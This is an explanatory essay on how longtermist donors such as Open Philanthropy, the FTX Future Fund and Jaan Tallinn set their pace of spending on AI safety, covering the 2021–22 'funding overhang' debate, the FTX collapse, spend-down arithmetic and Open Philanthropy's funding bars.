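# How Longtermist Funders Set Their Pace of Spending on AI Safety, and What Formal Timing Models Had to Do With It

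## What a spending rate is and who sets one

Longtermism is the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, and that influencing the long-run future is among the most important things anyone can do because so many people may live in it. Longtermist donors look for threats that could end human history early or permanently set it on a bad course, and most rank advanced artificial intelligence high among them.

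AI safety is the work of preventing an AI catastrophe of that kind. It includes research on detecting misbehaviour in AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, policy work and training people for all of these. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz is the field's largest donor, gave the usual argument for funding it through charity in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She said that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reason to make sure it is safe. Outside AI companies and governments, the field is funded largely by donations, and most of the money comes from a few people. Each of them has to decide every year how much to spend and how much to keep.

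### Rate, capital, commitment and bar

A donor who has set aside $1 billion for giving and grants $40 million a year has a spending rate of 4%. The $1 billion is the donor's capital, meaning everything the donor intends to give away, whether or not it is already in a foundation. The rate can change considerably depending on what is counted as capital. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put Tuna and Moskovitz's combined wealth at $20 billion in the headline and Moskovitz's own at $10 billion in the text. The couple had given more than $600 million that year, which is more than 3% of the larger figure and more than 6% of the smaller.

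A commitment is money promised in a grant decision. If a donor promises a research group $12 million over three years, all $12 million counts as a commitment this year, although the donor may pay out only $4 million of it by year's end. Total commitments can therefore jump well before anyone spends the money, and part of a jump may only reflect longer grants.

The funding bar is the lowest value for money at which the donor will still make a grant. For a given list of proposals, choosing the spending rate also sets the bar, and vice versa. If the donor had spent $60 million instead of $40 million, the extra $20 million would have gone to proposals it had judged too weak to fund. Each further dollar spent in the same year tends to achieve less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

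A funder may set both a budget and a bar and find that neither limits its spending. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Tuna and Moskovitz, had a budget of 5% of available capital in 2016. Its bar was that a grant should do more good than giving the same money to some of the poorest people in the world. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, reported that the year's grants would exceed $100 million and still fall well short of the budget. Spending was limited by how many good grants a young staff could find and investigate. This limit is called absorptive capacity, the amount of money that grantmakers and grantees can use well in a year.

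Whether 4% is slow depends on what the capital earns. At a return of 7%, the donor with $1 billion ends the year with about $1.03 billion and will never run out. To use up the money in twenty years, known as the spend-down horizon, the same donor would have to give about $94 million a year. Tuna and Moskovitz aim to spend down in their lifetimes, and Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described their giving as close to the level that fits that aim.

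### Spending now or later

A donor who invests at 7% a year can make twice the grants in about ten years, and will also know more by then. Patient philanthropy is the view that, for these reasons, someone who values future people equally should often invest now and give much later. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund on this principle. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page describes the fund as an "emergency fund" that invests contributions until exceptional opportunities appear.

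In his 2016 post, Karnofsky calculated what better knowledge might be worth. He compared a dollar given immediately to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with the "last dollar" that Open Philanthropy would spend from its capital many years later. He listed four ways in which something much better might turn up: a change of view about the far future, a change of view about animals, an outstanding cause such as AI risk that could absorb billions, and "unknown unknowns". If each has an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift today, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Even if the saved dollar achieved nothing in the other 66% of cases, its expected value would be 5 × 0.34, or about 1.7, times that of a dollar given now.

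Taken alone, this view of the last dollar implied giving GiveWell's charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million, about the same as at the end of the previous year, because the view was "very tentative, unstable" and he did not want to change a large budget sharply each time such a view changed.

Funders who wait can miss opportunities. Tuna regrets that Open Philanthropy was slow to take up lead poisoning after identifying it as a possible cause to fund in 2019. It waited partly to get more data, and in the meantime lead went on damaging children's brains.

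Early money can also make a field grow. Berger's example in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a side project of some students. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger picked this case knowing how it turned out, and plenty of early grants must have achieved little. The case also seems to me to support entering a field early more than spending at a high rate, since $250,000 is a trivial share of a fortune in the billions. Berger adds that the early field was short of talent and clear strategy, so a much larger budget might not have bought much more.

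Unlike most causes, AI safety may have a deadline, which is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. After that, a donor's unspent money may be useless for AI safety, either because the outcome is settled or because AI systems do the safety research themselves. In an invented example, money grows at 7% a year, and each year there is a fixed chance that AGI arrives and makes whatever is left worthless. With a 3% yearly chance, a dollar kept for ten years is worth $1.45 on average. With a 10% chance, it is worth 69 cents. The break-even point is about 6.5%. People's AI timelines (their probabilities for when AI able to transform the world will arrive) differ by far more than these two chances do, so two careful donors can do the same calculation and reach opposite answers about whether to wait.

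The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which are why even a donor who expects AGI soon does not spend everything this year. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's longest-standing large donors, raised this problem when a reader of *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* asked whether he had an end-game for his giving in light of short AGI timelines. He replied that he had "no plan". He said the timelines were quite uncertain, and even if money were certain to stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

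### The funders

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and they report in *Our Story* that it has distributed more than $5 billion. A joint project between Good Ventures and GiveWell became Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Open Philanthropy now serves other donors too, but Good Ventures still provides most of the money.

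Open Philanthropy's staff choose and investigate grants, but the couple can overrule them. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller causes and, by default, enter no new ones for the time being. It said the decision was made by Good Ventures "and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". The growing list of causes had stretched its leaders' time and energy too thin. So even if a researcher at Open Philanthropy worked out an ideal spending rate, the couple would still have to adopt it.

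The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, the fund promised at least $100 million in grants that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. FTX collapsed that November.

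Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, decides alone how much to give. From 2020 to 2024, Tallinn followed a published rule that set each year's minimum at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* giving $22 million in 2021, when the minimum was $14.4 million. In 2024, Tallinn gave $51 million, and the minimum was $42 million. The rule roughly ties giving to wealth and does not depend on AI timelines.

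Much of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund". Independent assessors recommend grants and the donors pay for them. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, and the main round came to $63.64 million. The fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million, and Moskovitz's joining probably explains much of the difference.

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled large and small donations and made small grants, often to individuals. Most of its managers had other jobs. It belonged to EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 and totaling just under $35 million. The managers closed the fund in the summer of 2026. One of them explains in *Closing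 the LTFF* that they had other work that felt more valuable, and that grants to individuals and other unusual recipients had brought legal complications.

At Founders Pledge, the money belongs to the members. *Give more, better* reports that, as of March 2026, more than 2,000 members had pledged over $12 billion and donated more than $1.8 billion. These totals cover every kind of charity, so they are a poor guide to AI safety funding. Besides the Patient Philanthropy Fund, Founders Pledge has a fund for global catastrophic risks, which it opened in 2022.

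Two newcomers, the donors from the AI company Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, could become larger than any of these funders except Good Ventures, and perhaps larger than Good Ventures too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes then estimated that wealth at $3.7 billion each, which put the pledges at about $21 billion. The estimate left out a near doubling of Anthropic's valuation that was already under discussion. Many employees also intend to give. Each donor will decide how much to give to AI safety and how soon. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and works on several causes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its "AI resilience" team, which covers AI model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

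### Why a few donors set the pace

The mid-2026 digest *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025. Its rough figures add up to about $554 million, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of that, and the next largest, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million. Coefficient's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower total of $351 million for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants. Coefficient's share is about 70% on either figure, so doubling its grants would raise the field's income by roughly 70% if other funders gave the same amount as before, compared with about 30% if all the others doubled theirs and Coefficient did not.

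The other funders are a weak check on this, because their money and people overlap. Open Philanthropy had given Founders Pledge over $8.7 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Founders Pledge* entry. Tallinn gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2016, Karnofsky singled out two people for their advice on the last dollar, and one was Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. A mistaken idea about timing could therefore affect most of the field's spending without any funder having reasoned about it independently.

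The pace of spending also affects how many projects there are to fund later. A research group hires when it has money or a firm promise of it, and the people it trains start the next groups. Coefficient gives this as a reason to spend quickly, because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money now worth more to them than money in two years. A donor who funds little therefore sees few projects ready for funding, and may conclude that there is little to fund and that a low spending rate is right.

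A donor also can't simply decide to spend faster, because someone has to find projects to fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists with tens of billions of dollars to place in the next several years, and very few advisers able to place it. It is a recruitment notice for Coefficient, which has an incentive to stress the shortage, but the unspent budget of 2016 also suggests there is one.

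Because these choices matter so much, researchers have built timing models, which use assumptions about investment returns, the chance of catastrophe and grant opportunities to calculate the best schedule of spending. These models may have guided donors, or they may have supplied reasons for what donors had already chosen. At least two of the rates were set without them. Tallinn's was a multiple of the price of ether. Open Philanthropy's 5% dates from 2015, when it wanted to spend "a relatively small percentage" while it was still learning. Its staff wrote that this phrase "maps intuitively to 5%". A model could have guided a later rate only if it existed before the decision and someone with the power to set the rate knew its result. The best evidence of that influence would be a rate that changed when the model's result changed.

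## The growth in funds and the turn toward faster spending, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 and 2021, technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply, and the fortunes behind longtermist giving rose with them. By early 2022, some of the people most closely involved with this money were arguing that donors should spend it much faster.

### Counting the money

Their argument started from an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd put the capital committed to effective altruism at $46.1 billion in July 2021. That figure covered every cause the movement supports, including global health and animal welfare, and Todd gave no separate total for AI safety.

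Two fortunes made up 85% of the total. Todd took Forbes's figure of $25 billion for Moskovitz and Tuna and assumed they would give away 90% of it, or $22.5 billion. He entered $16.5 billion for the founders of FTX. Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion in April 2021. In July a private funding round valued FTX at $18 billion, and Forbes estimated that this would raise his wealth to $16.2 billion.

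The remaining $7.1 billion came from five smaller items, most of them guesses. Todd counted $2 billion for other cryptocurrency donors, a quarter of what Founders Pledge's members had pledged, a fifth of what Giving What We Can's members had pledged, and half a billion for medium-sized donors. The largest of the five was $3.3 billion for GiveWell's other donors. These people had not set aside any such sum. Todd assumed they would go on giving $100 million a year and converted that stream into a lump sum at a discount rate of 4%. (A level $100 million a year for ever is worth $2.5 billion at 4%. It takes a rate of 3% to reach $3.3 billion.)

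Todd warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. That October, in the 80,000 Hours talk *The growth of effective altruism*, he said the figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

The growth rate was less certain than the total. Todd guessed that committed capital had been about $10 billion in 2015, so it had grown 4.6 times, which he gave as 37% a year over five years. But 2015 to mid-2021 is closer to six years, which lowers the rate to 29% a year. Capital excluding FTX, which did not exist in 2015, grew about 20% a year, which is still fast but close to what a good run in technology shares would produce.

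For yearly spending, Todd used his early-2020 estimate of $420 million, about 60% of which was Open Philanthropy's average giving from 2017 to 2019. Dividing $420 million by $46.1 billion gives 0.9%, though Todd described the rate as just over 1%. In early 2020 he had thought longtermist donors were giving closer to 3%. The two rates cover different groups of donors, but more simply, the new rate was lower because Todd had divided spending from before the boom by asset prices at its height. He had not found that anyone was giving less.

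*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimated similar rates for AI safety alone, between 1% and 3%. Open Philanthropy had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion committed. The paper assumed that at least a sixth of this was meant for AI, which makes the rate at most just under 3%. If Open Philanthropy had meant a third of its capital for AI, the rate would have been about 1.3%. For the Future Fund, the paper assumed that a tenth of its $16.6 billion was meant for AI and divided $31 million of AI grants by that amount to get 1.9%.

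### The case for spending faster

The argument based on these numbers was that funds had grown beyond what the available people and projects could use, so donors were spending too small a share each year. The conclusion was that donors should accept a lower funding bar and look for much bigger projects.

Todd compared the growth in capital with the growth in the number of committed people, which he estimated at 10% to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. He called the excess of money a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with made-up numbers. Suppose donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each. With 2,500 members in 2015, that costs $75 million a year. If donors withdraw 2% of their $10 billion in capital each year, they have $200 million to spend and $125 million left over. With 7,500 members and $50 billion in 2021, they spend $225 million of the $1 billion they withdraw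 and have $775 million left over, so the surplus grows about sixfold while the membership triples.

For the second step, Todd needed some idea of the right rate. He cited the 2020 EA Leaders Forum, a meeting of senior people in the movement, where the median answer was that donors should aim to give 3% of capital a year. He added that even people fairly sympathetic to patient philanthropy wanted more than 1%. These figures were opinions, and Todd called the argument "fairly weak by itself" because the quality of the available projects and the ability to make good grants also matter. He made only a small update toward giving now. The low rate could also be explained by Open Philanthropy's decision to hold its giving level after 2017 while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff.

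Estimates of Bankman-Fried's wealth had reached $24 billion by the time *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) appeared. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had co-founded 80,000 Hours and now worked on the Future Fund's team, wrote it in a personal capacity. He said he was unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy but still thought that giving should rise greatly. Even if donors aimed only to spend the return on their capital, at 5% after inflation they would have to give about $2 billion a year, and he thought that spending even that much well would be a huge challenge.

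MacAskill therefore proposed judging grants differently when money is plentiful. The best project when money is scarce is the one that achieves the most per dollar, but a funder with plenty of money may achieve more in total through a project that can absorb $100 million at a somewhat lower value per dollar. It also makes sense to try things out instead of studying them at length. In MacAskill's example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other leads to a way to spend $100 million that achieves 20% more per dollar than the funder's last dollar of spending. The trials cost $10 million, and the discovery is worth an extra $20 million.

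MacAskill's example is sound given its assumptions, but all of the gain comes from the follow-up spending. He assumes that the $100 million will still be there when the successful project needs it. If the chance of that is below 50%, the trials lose money on average.

He gave other reasons to speed up. He estimated that about $200 million of spending on outreach had generated more than $30 billion in potential donations, a ratio of 150 to 1. Most of that was from FTX, but he thought that even a sceptic who doubted anyone could repeat FTX should put the ratio well above 10 to 1. On the same logic, he calculated that a $200 introductory retreat pays for itself if it has more than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring someone to earn and donate $100 million. He also argued that building the capacity to spend keeps options open, because a funder who has it can choose not to use it, while a funder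 who lacks it needs years to build it.

A timing model appears in the essay once, in a footnote. MacAskill cited a "very simple model" by the economist Phil Trammell to support the remark that even patient donors should spend a low single-digit percentage each year. Its recommended spending rate was 2.4% a year for a donor living at a moderately influential time, and 0.83% if influence stayed flat for fifty years and then fell to a tenth of that level. MacAskill warned readers not to rely on either number.

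Taken at face value, the model's recommended rates would not have helped the argument for faster spending much, because a reader could have used them just as easily to defend the existing pace. MacAskill's other figures imply that effective altruists would move about $1 billion in 2022 out of roughly $40 billion, or 2.5%. That is about the rate the model gave for its more urgent case, and half of the 5% he used as a working assumption. The FTX founders were spending more slowly, at about 1%, which is between the model's two recommended rates.

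### What the critics feared

MacAskill was partly answering a debate already under way on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In March 2022 Nathan Young had posted that he felt anxious about all the money available. In April George Rosenfeld warned that free spending could damage both the movement's image and its thinking. Another post from this period, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, reported that online groups had formed to game grant applications. Its author blamed offers like that of the Atlas Fellowship, a programme that gave high-school students unconditional $50,000 scholarships, and argued that people who would never have cheated for a small grant might do so for more than most adults earn in a year.

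MacAskill accepted much of this. He worried that people would come to believe whatever attracted funding, and that mediocre projects would continue because nobody made them stop. He also considered a bad reputation one of the gravest threats to the movement, and knew that extravagance puts off students in particular. His remedies were fairly mild. He wanted funders to diversify who makes decisions, show that they take spending seriously, and praise organisations that close when their results disappoint. He cited No Lean Season, a development charity that closed after a randomised trial found less impact than hoped and after it had to end its relationship with a partner.

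He still thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. He argued that critics notice a wasteful project, but nobody gets blamed for not founding an organisation. He pointed to the Gates Foundation, which gave about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation, and whose founders wanted to spend everything within twenty years of their deaths. Even so, the wealth behind it had more than tripled since 2000.

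MacAskill listed the strongest objections to scaling up as that it could do lasting damage to the movement's culture, that enormous sums might be useful at a later moment (for computing power just before AGI, for example), and that returns might diminish extremely quickly. He did not list the chance that the money would disappear, though he mentioned elsewhere that funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". He argued that funders should prepare mainly for having more money, because they would have more impact if they did.

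This seems to be the essay's weakest point. A funder with $100 billion does have more to lose from being unprepared than one with $10 billion, because it can do more. But preparing for growth means encouraging people to leave their jobs, hire staff and start organisations. If the money shrinks, those people bear much of the harm, and the capacity that MacAskill described as an option comes with salaries that someone still has to pay.

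### The Future Fund

The Future Fund tried to put the new standards into practice. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, a large amount for the field. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* put Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants at around $100 million a year, so even the Future Fund's minimum would have matched them.

The FTX Future Fund explained its pace by what it wanted to learn. Its main goal for 2022 was "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and it was especially keen on projects that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The launch post has no timing model and no calculation behind either end of its range of $100 million to $1 billion. Those amounts are 0.4% and 4.2% of Bankman-Fried's estimated $24 billion, a range wide enough to fit almost any view of how patient a donor should be.

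The team was familiar with theoretical work. MacAskill knew Trammell's model well enough to cite it, and Aschenbrenner had written a paper in 2020 on the trade-off between economic growth and existential risk. The team did not mention either as an influence when it announced the target.

The fund had to spend at this scale with a handful of staff and no specialists in any cause. It started with an open call, publishing a long list of projects it wanted to see and giving people three weeks to apply. It received more than 1,700 applications.

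Its second answer was regranting, in which a funder gives other people a budget to grant on its behalf. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars. The budgets expired after about six months, which gave regrantors a reason to act quickly. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. Its staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems, and largely left the regrantor to judge the grant's merit.

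*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. It had passed its minimum for the year in four months. AI accounted for 76 of the grants but only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Work on effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes $30 million.

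Regranting had by then grown to more than 100 regrantors, with over $100 million set aside for them. Together they had made 168 grants worth $31 million, though more than half of them had made none. Staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. They approved one within 24 hours, for a law student who had to choose between biosecurity policy and an offer from a law firm. The open call had accepted 4% of applications and produced 69 grants worth about $26 million.

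However, the fund distributed most of the money through ordinary staff grants rather than its new methods. Its staff made 25 grants worth $73 million, an average of almost $3 million each, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship. The fund spent quickly mainly because a few people made large grants.

Beckstead and colleagues were most excited about regranting, and said that most regrants went to projects the fund would not otherwise have known about. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, which had attracted fewer new founders than they had hoped. But they said it was too early to tell whether the new projects were going well, and grants that look "reasonable" when approved are easy to find. They planned to estimate the grants' cost-effectiveness "more thoroughly" later in the year, so the fund had increased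 its spending before it had a settled way to define its funding bar.

### Open Philanthropy's plan to double and triple

Open Philanthropy was also speeding up, with more staff and more analysis. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced that Open Philanthropy would lower its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%. His reasons included that it expected to have more assets to give away and that it expected other donors to do more similar giving.

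Open Philanthropy's wider plan followed in 2022, when Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it had recommended more than $400 million in grants in 2021. They aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025, to at least $1.2 billion a year. To manage this growth, they planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and more than 100 over four years. Much of the money was for global health. Open Philanthropy had announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations for 2021 alone, while Cook and Corlouer put its AI spending that year at $80 million.

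Open Philanthropy did not double its grants in 2022 as planned. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported more than $650 million in grants for 2022, an increase of about 60%. Open Philanthropy had changed its plans in the middle of the year because falling share prices had reduced its assets. The shortfall was about $150 million, the same amount by which it cut its planned gift to GiveWell's charities. Longtermist grants grew, and hiring went better than planned, with 38 new staff. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend more than $700 million in 2023, but it no longer had a definite goal for 2024 and 2025.

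Its assets lost almost half their value over 2022. Its spending in dollars rose by about 60%, but its spending rate, measured against capital at the end of each year, roughly tripled. Most of the increase in the rate came from the fall in the stock market, so the rate alone would make spending appear to have accelerated much more than it did.

### How the count went wrong

Todd noticed the change early, writing in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (July 2022) that the overhang seemed to have gone away. A year before, he had expected it to last at least another five years. He now preferred to talk about the funding bar going up or down, because "overhang" suggested that there was a correct amount of money and that any excess had nowhere to go.

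People still kept using Todd's table. That July, Ugarte drew on it in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* to make a new estimate of the movement's funds. In October, Cook and Corlouer set the starting sum for their timing model by adding Forbes's latest figures for Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried to Todd's 2021 figure for everyone else.

| Source of capital | July 2021 ($ billion) | October 2022 ($ billion) |
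|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 22.5 | 8.2 |
| FTX founders (2022: Bankman-Fried only) | 16.5 | 17.0 |
| All other donors | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Total | 46.1 | 32.3 |

The October figures date from the 6th. On 14 November, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune had almost entirely disappeared. In less than six weeks, $17 billion of the $32.3 billion, or 53%, had gone, leaving $15.3 billion.

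The exact share is uncertain because the estimates of other donors' wealth were poor. Cook and Corlouer left out Gary Wang, another FTX founder, whose publicly estimated wealth in May was $5.9 billion. Including him would raise FTX's share to 60%. Forbes probably underestimated Moskovitz's wealth, and correcting that would lower FTX's share. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) quotes a reply from Moskovitz that Bloomberg's estimate was close except for about $3 billion already in foundations, and that Forbes's was roughly half of Bloomberg's. If Moskovitz's wealth in October was $15 billion, for example, Bankman-Fried's share was 43%. Under any of these assumptions, about half of the capital vanished.

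The $17 billion was mostly a paper valuation, so it had never been money that anyone could grant. It applied the price investors had recently paid for small stakes in a private company to the founders' much larger stakes. Todd noted in the 80,000 Hours article that the price would probably have crashed if the founders had tried to sell a large part of their holdings. He also wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. He advised smaller donors to hold different assets from the large donors, so that the movement's wealth would not all fall at once.

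But the table did not adjust for these warnings. It counted the full $16.5 billion in the total, which was then used to calculate the spending rate. Using the full figure is defensible, since a market price already averages over good and bad outcomes, but funders run into trouble when they treat that average as a steady income. FTX was worth either a great deal or almost nothing, and a research group that hires based on the average can't pay its staff in the second case.

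Relying on expected donors caused a similar problem. Todd left possible new billionaires out of the total, but he thought it more likely than not that one worth about $20 billion would appear within a few years, which was partly why he expected the overhang to last. MacAskill thought future funding would be considerably larger "in expectation". Berger lowered a funding bar partly because of what others would give. Each judgement was reasonable alone, but together they meant that several funders and advisers were relying on much the same boom. When it ended, donors who had counted on the others lost that support as their own assets fell.

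Excluding Bankman-Fried's wealth and the Future Fund's grants changes the spending rate enough to reverse the argument. MacAskill estimated that effective altruists would move about $1 billion in 2022, including $300 million from the Future Fund. That was 3.1% of $32.3 billion, close to the 3% that the movement's leaders had favoured in 2020 and well below the 5% return MacAskill used as a starting point. Without them, the remaining donors were moving about $700 million out of $15.3 billion, or 4.6%, well above the leaders' target even though these donors had made no additional grants.

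## How Open Philanthropy worked out a spending rate

After FTX collapsed, Tuna and Moskovitz held more than half of the remaining capital, so the field's pace of spending depended largely on how Open Philanthropy set the couple's spending rate. For their capital as a whole, Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned from the number of years in which the couple wanted to give it all away. The staff also simulated fifty years of possible grants for global health, but not for AI safety.

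### The 5% rule

Open Philanthropy budgeted 5% of available capital in 2015 and 2016 as a starting point. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) gives two reasons for the number. First, American law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% a year, so a donor who spends less is slow by the standards of large foundations. The law itself hardly affected Tuna and Moskovitz, who held most of the money as personal wealth. Second, 5% was roughly the return they could expect after inflation, so spending that much would keep their capital about level.

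But the couple wanted to give away nearly all of their money in their lifetimes, so Open Philanthropy planned to raise the percentage later. It expected to reach "peak giving" once it had enough staff to evaluate grants at full scale, and only then to spend fast enough to use up the money in time.

Work in rich countries could not easily beat the benchmark that went with the budget, which was giving cash to extremely poor people. The average American had about 100 times as much to live on as those people, so a grant that mainly helped Americans had to return more than $100 in benefits for each dollar spent. Staff were more lenient with early grants in an unfamiliar cause, which they made partly to learn.

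In 2015, GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give $44.4 million to its top charities. It based this amount on a rule for sharing the cost with other donors, not on either number. Good Ventures would pay for all of the most urgent needs, which came to $24.9 million, or for half of a longer list of good opportunities, whichever was more. The 5% budget would have capped the amount, but total grants were too low to reach it. A year later, Karnofsky wrote that the staff applied their framework for giving now or later "very loosely and informally".

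### Working back from a horizon

A donor with a fixed spend-down horizon can calculate a rate with the formula that banks use for level mortgage payments. If the capital earns a return r each year and the donor wants to make equal grants at the end of each year for T years, the yearly grants as a share of starting capital are:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5% return after inflation, the formula gives a spending rate of 8.0% for a 20-year horizon and 5.5% for a 50-year horizon. As the horizon lengthens, the spending rate approaches the rate of return, so the 5% rule of 2015 matches the formula's result for a donor who never intends to run out of money.

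These are shares of the starting capital. The grants stay the same size while the capital shrinks, so the share of remaining capital spent rises every year. On the 20-year plan, it rises from 8% in the first year to 13% in the eleventh.

For AI safety, the amount of money the donor still has when AGI arrives matters most. The table shows where each plan stands after ten years, as percentages of starting capital, and includes a ten-year plan for comparison.

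| Horizon | Grants each year | Total granted after ten years | Still held after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.0% | 130% | 0% |
| 20 years | 8.0% | 80% | 62% |
| 50 years | 5.5% | 55% | 94% |

Suppose a donor sets aside $1 billion for AI safety, and AGI arrives in year ten and makes leftover money useless for that purpose. On the 50-year plan, the donor has by then granted about $550 million and still has $940 million. On the 20-year plan, the donor still has $620 million. A donor who had known the date could have granted 2.4 times as much each year as on the 50-year plan.

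Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A donor who plans to spend everything within ten years will have nothing left in year eleven if AGI takes longer, and safety work may matter even more by then. A donor on a longer plan can speed up if AGI starts to look close, but would then have to find good uses for hundreds of millions of dollars at short notice. Returns also diminish, so 2.4 times the grants would achieve less than 2.4 times as much.

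The formula's main weakness here is that T is based on the donors' life expectancy, which has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. The difference between 20 and 50 years still affects decisions, because Open Philanthropy used horizons in that range when it reset the bar for its longtermist grants in 2023.

### How Open Philanthropy measures a grant

The global health simulation produced a funding bar as well as a spending rate. Open Philanthropy states its bars as multiples of "1x", the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The staff assume that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year.

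Open Philanthropy measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each roughly a year of healthy life lost. In November 2021 it doubled the value it placed on preventing one, from $50,000 to $100,000. A grant at 1,000x therefore prevents a DALY for every $100 spent, and a grant at 2,000x prevents one for every $50.

In the same post, Open Philanthropy set the bar at roughly 1,000x, the number it had used since 2019. Because it now gave health more weight, the old bar would have been about 1,300x in the new units, so keeping the same number amounted to the 20% cut that Berger announced a week later. The staff were not confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were correct to within a factor of two.

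GiveWell uses a different scale, on which 1x is the value of cash transfers to very poor people. In 2021, Open Philanthropy estimated that 7x to 8x on GiveWell's scale was about 900x to 1,100x on its own scale.

### Simulating fifty years of grants

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) starts from an ideal procedure. A funder would list every grant it could make over the next fifty years and rank them by how much good each does per dollar. It would then set aside money for each grant in order, starting with the best, until the money ran out. The good per dollar of the last grant funded would be the bar for everything else.

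The ranking has to allow for investment returns, which at 7% a year double the money in about ten years. Imagine a funder with $250 million and four possible grants of $100 million each. Three are available now, at 1,500x, 1,200x and 1,100x, and the fourth will be available in ten years, at 700x. The funder needs to set aside only $50 million today for the fourth grant, so that grant counts as 1,400x per dollar of today's money and ranks second. The funder can afford the grants at 1,500x, 1,400x and 1,200x, so the bar is 1,200x. The funder turns down the grant at 1,100x even though it still has $50 million in the bank. If its capital fell to $150 million, it would also turn down the grant at 1,200x, and the bar would rise to 1,400x.

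No funder can list its next fifty years of grants, so the staff used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain factors. Open Philanthropy described some of these factors in a footnote. Child deaths and extreme poverty will probably decline, leaving fewer of the best giving opportunities, and new funders may take others. But waiting brings investment returns, and research may find something better to fund.

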